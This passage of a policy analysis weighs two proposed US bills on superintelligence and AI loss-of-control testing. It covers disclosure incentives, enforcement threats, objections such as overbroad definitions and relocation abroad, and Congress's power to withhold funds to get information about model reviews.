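A third problem is that disclosure can reveal secrets. If publishing its evidence harms a developer as much as a score two points worse would, only those with scores of 1 to 5 will publish, and the worst five will stay silent. Confidential disclosure reduces that harm, which is a good argument for the classified testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. But members of Congress would then depend on what the department chose to tell them, much as MPs depend on AISI. The department would also have to stop spies from stealing any model weights it held.

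Finally, developers have to believe the threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an unused and untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". Suppose a ban would cost a company $10 billion, and it thinks Congress has a 5% chance of passing one. Its expected loss is $500 million. If preventing the ban meant revealing secrets worth $1 billion, the company would do better to say nothing. It might also hope that a competitor would disclose enough to satisfy Congress, since a ban would apply to them all.

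The threat in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is smaller but easier to carry out. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would cost it less than 2% of its revenue. The bill sets no maximum, but fines would have to be far above the minimum to deter such a company.

### Objections to the bills

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the Sanders–Casar bill defines its precursor traits far too broadly. The bill counts any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that current models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that developers already use.

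That reading seems right, but the sponsors may not regard it as a mistake. In the press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous abilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI. The sponsors did narrow the main definition, which in their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that merely matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

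The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has broad definitions. It counts a model as a loss-of-control case if the model departs from rules its designers set, which chatbots do every day. But under that bill testers would collect too much data, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill an engineer could go to prison.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI) and thought Republicans might support it. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. A workable definition would need a measure of how much AI speeds up a company's research, and the company holds the best evidence of that. Congress can pass a ban without the developers' data, but officials will need the data to enforce it.

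Another objection is that companies might move abroad or lose their lead to foreign competitors. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, concedes that stopping American companies is not enough, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba are openly trying to build superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore have the government seek international agreements and use export controls. Relocation is a weaker objection to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which applies to any company that releases a covered model in the American market. A developer that moved abroad would still have to cooperate or give up its American customers.

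A pause would also delay useful products. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the pause has no end date. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its agencies within about three months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but those agencies already existed. A president who disliked the AI department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, or could quickly fill them with people who wanted weak rules. If the ban on fine-tuning has no exception for repairs, a developer that found a dangerous weakness in a released model could not retrain the model to fix it.

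Sanders replies that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not make their products more advanced. His argument has some merit. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the heads of the largest developers think the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. A pause that applied to every American developer would remove part of that problem. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff.

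The most immediate obstacle is President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, so a ban would need many Republican votes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a better chance because it has a sponsor from each party.

Legislators might also pass a law short of a ban without waiting for the developers' data. On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

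### Questions attached to public money

Congress can also withhold money until it gets the information it wants. It can put this condition in the annual spending and defence bills, which presidents are reluctant to veto because the government needs them to pass. In December 2025, for example, Congress used the annual defence act to withhold a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

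Members could do the same to find out how the administration reviews new models. They could hold back part of the Commerce Secretary's travel budget until he answered their questions about CAISI and Fable 5. Taking the money from CAISI itself would be a mistake, because CAISI might then test fewer models.

This method is weaker than the three proposals because it applies to officials, who may not have the developer's internal papers, and because an agency can comply with a report that contains little detail. Congress could put pressure on developers directly by forbidding agencies to buy a model unless its developer had given a committee the full safety results. That would work on developers that want federal contracts, but one that earned enough from other customers could refuse.

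European legislators have less room to do this. MPs can reduce or reject the government's spending requests but can't attach conditions, and they almost always approve the requests. The European Parliament can put part of the Commission's budget in reserve until the Commission meets a condition, so MEPs could use this power to get answers about the AI Office's work.
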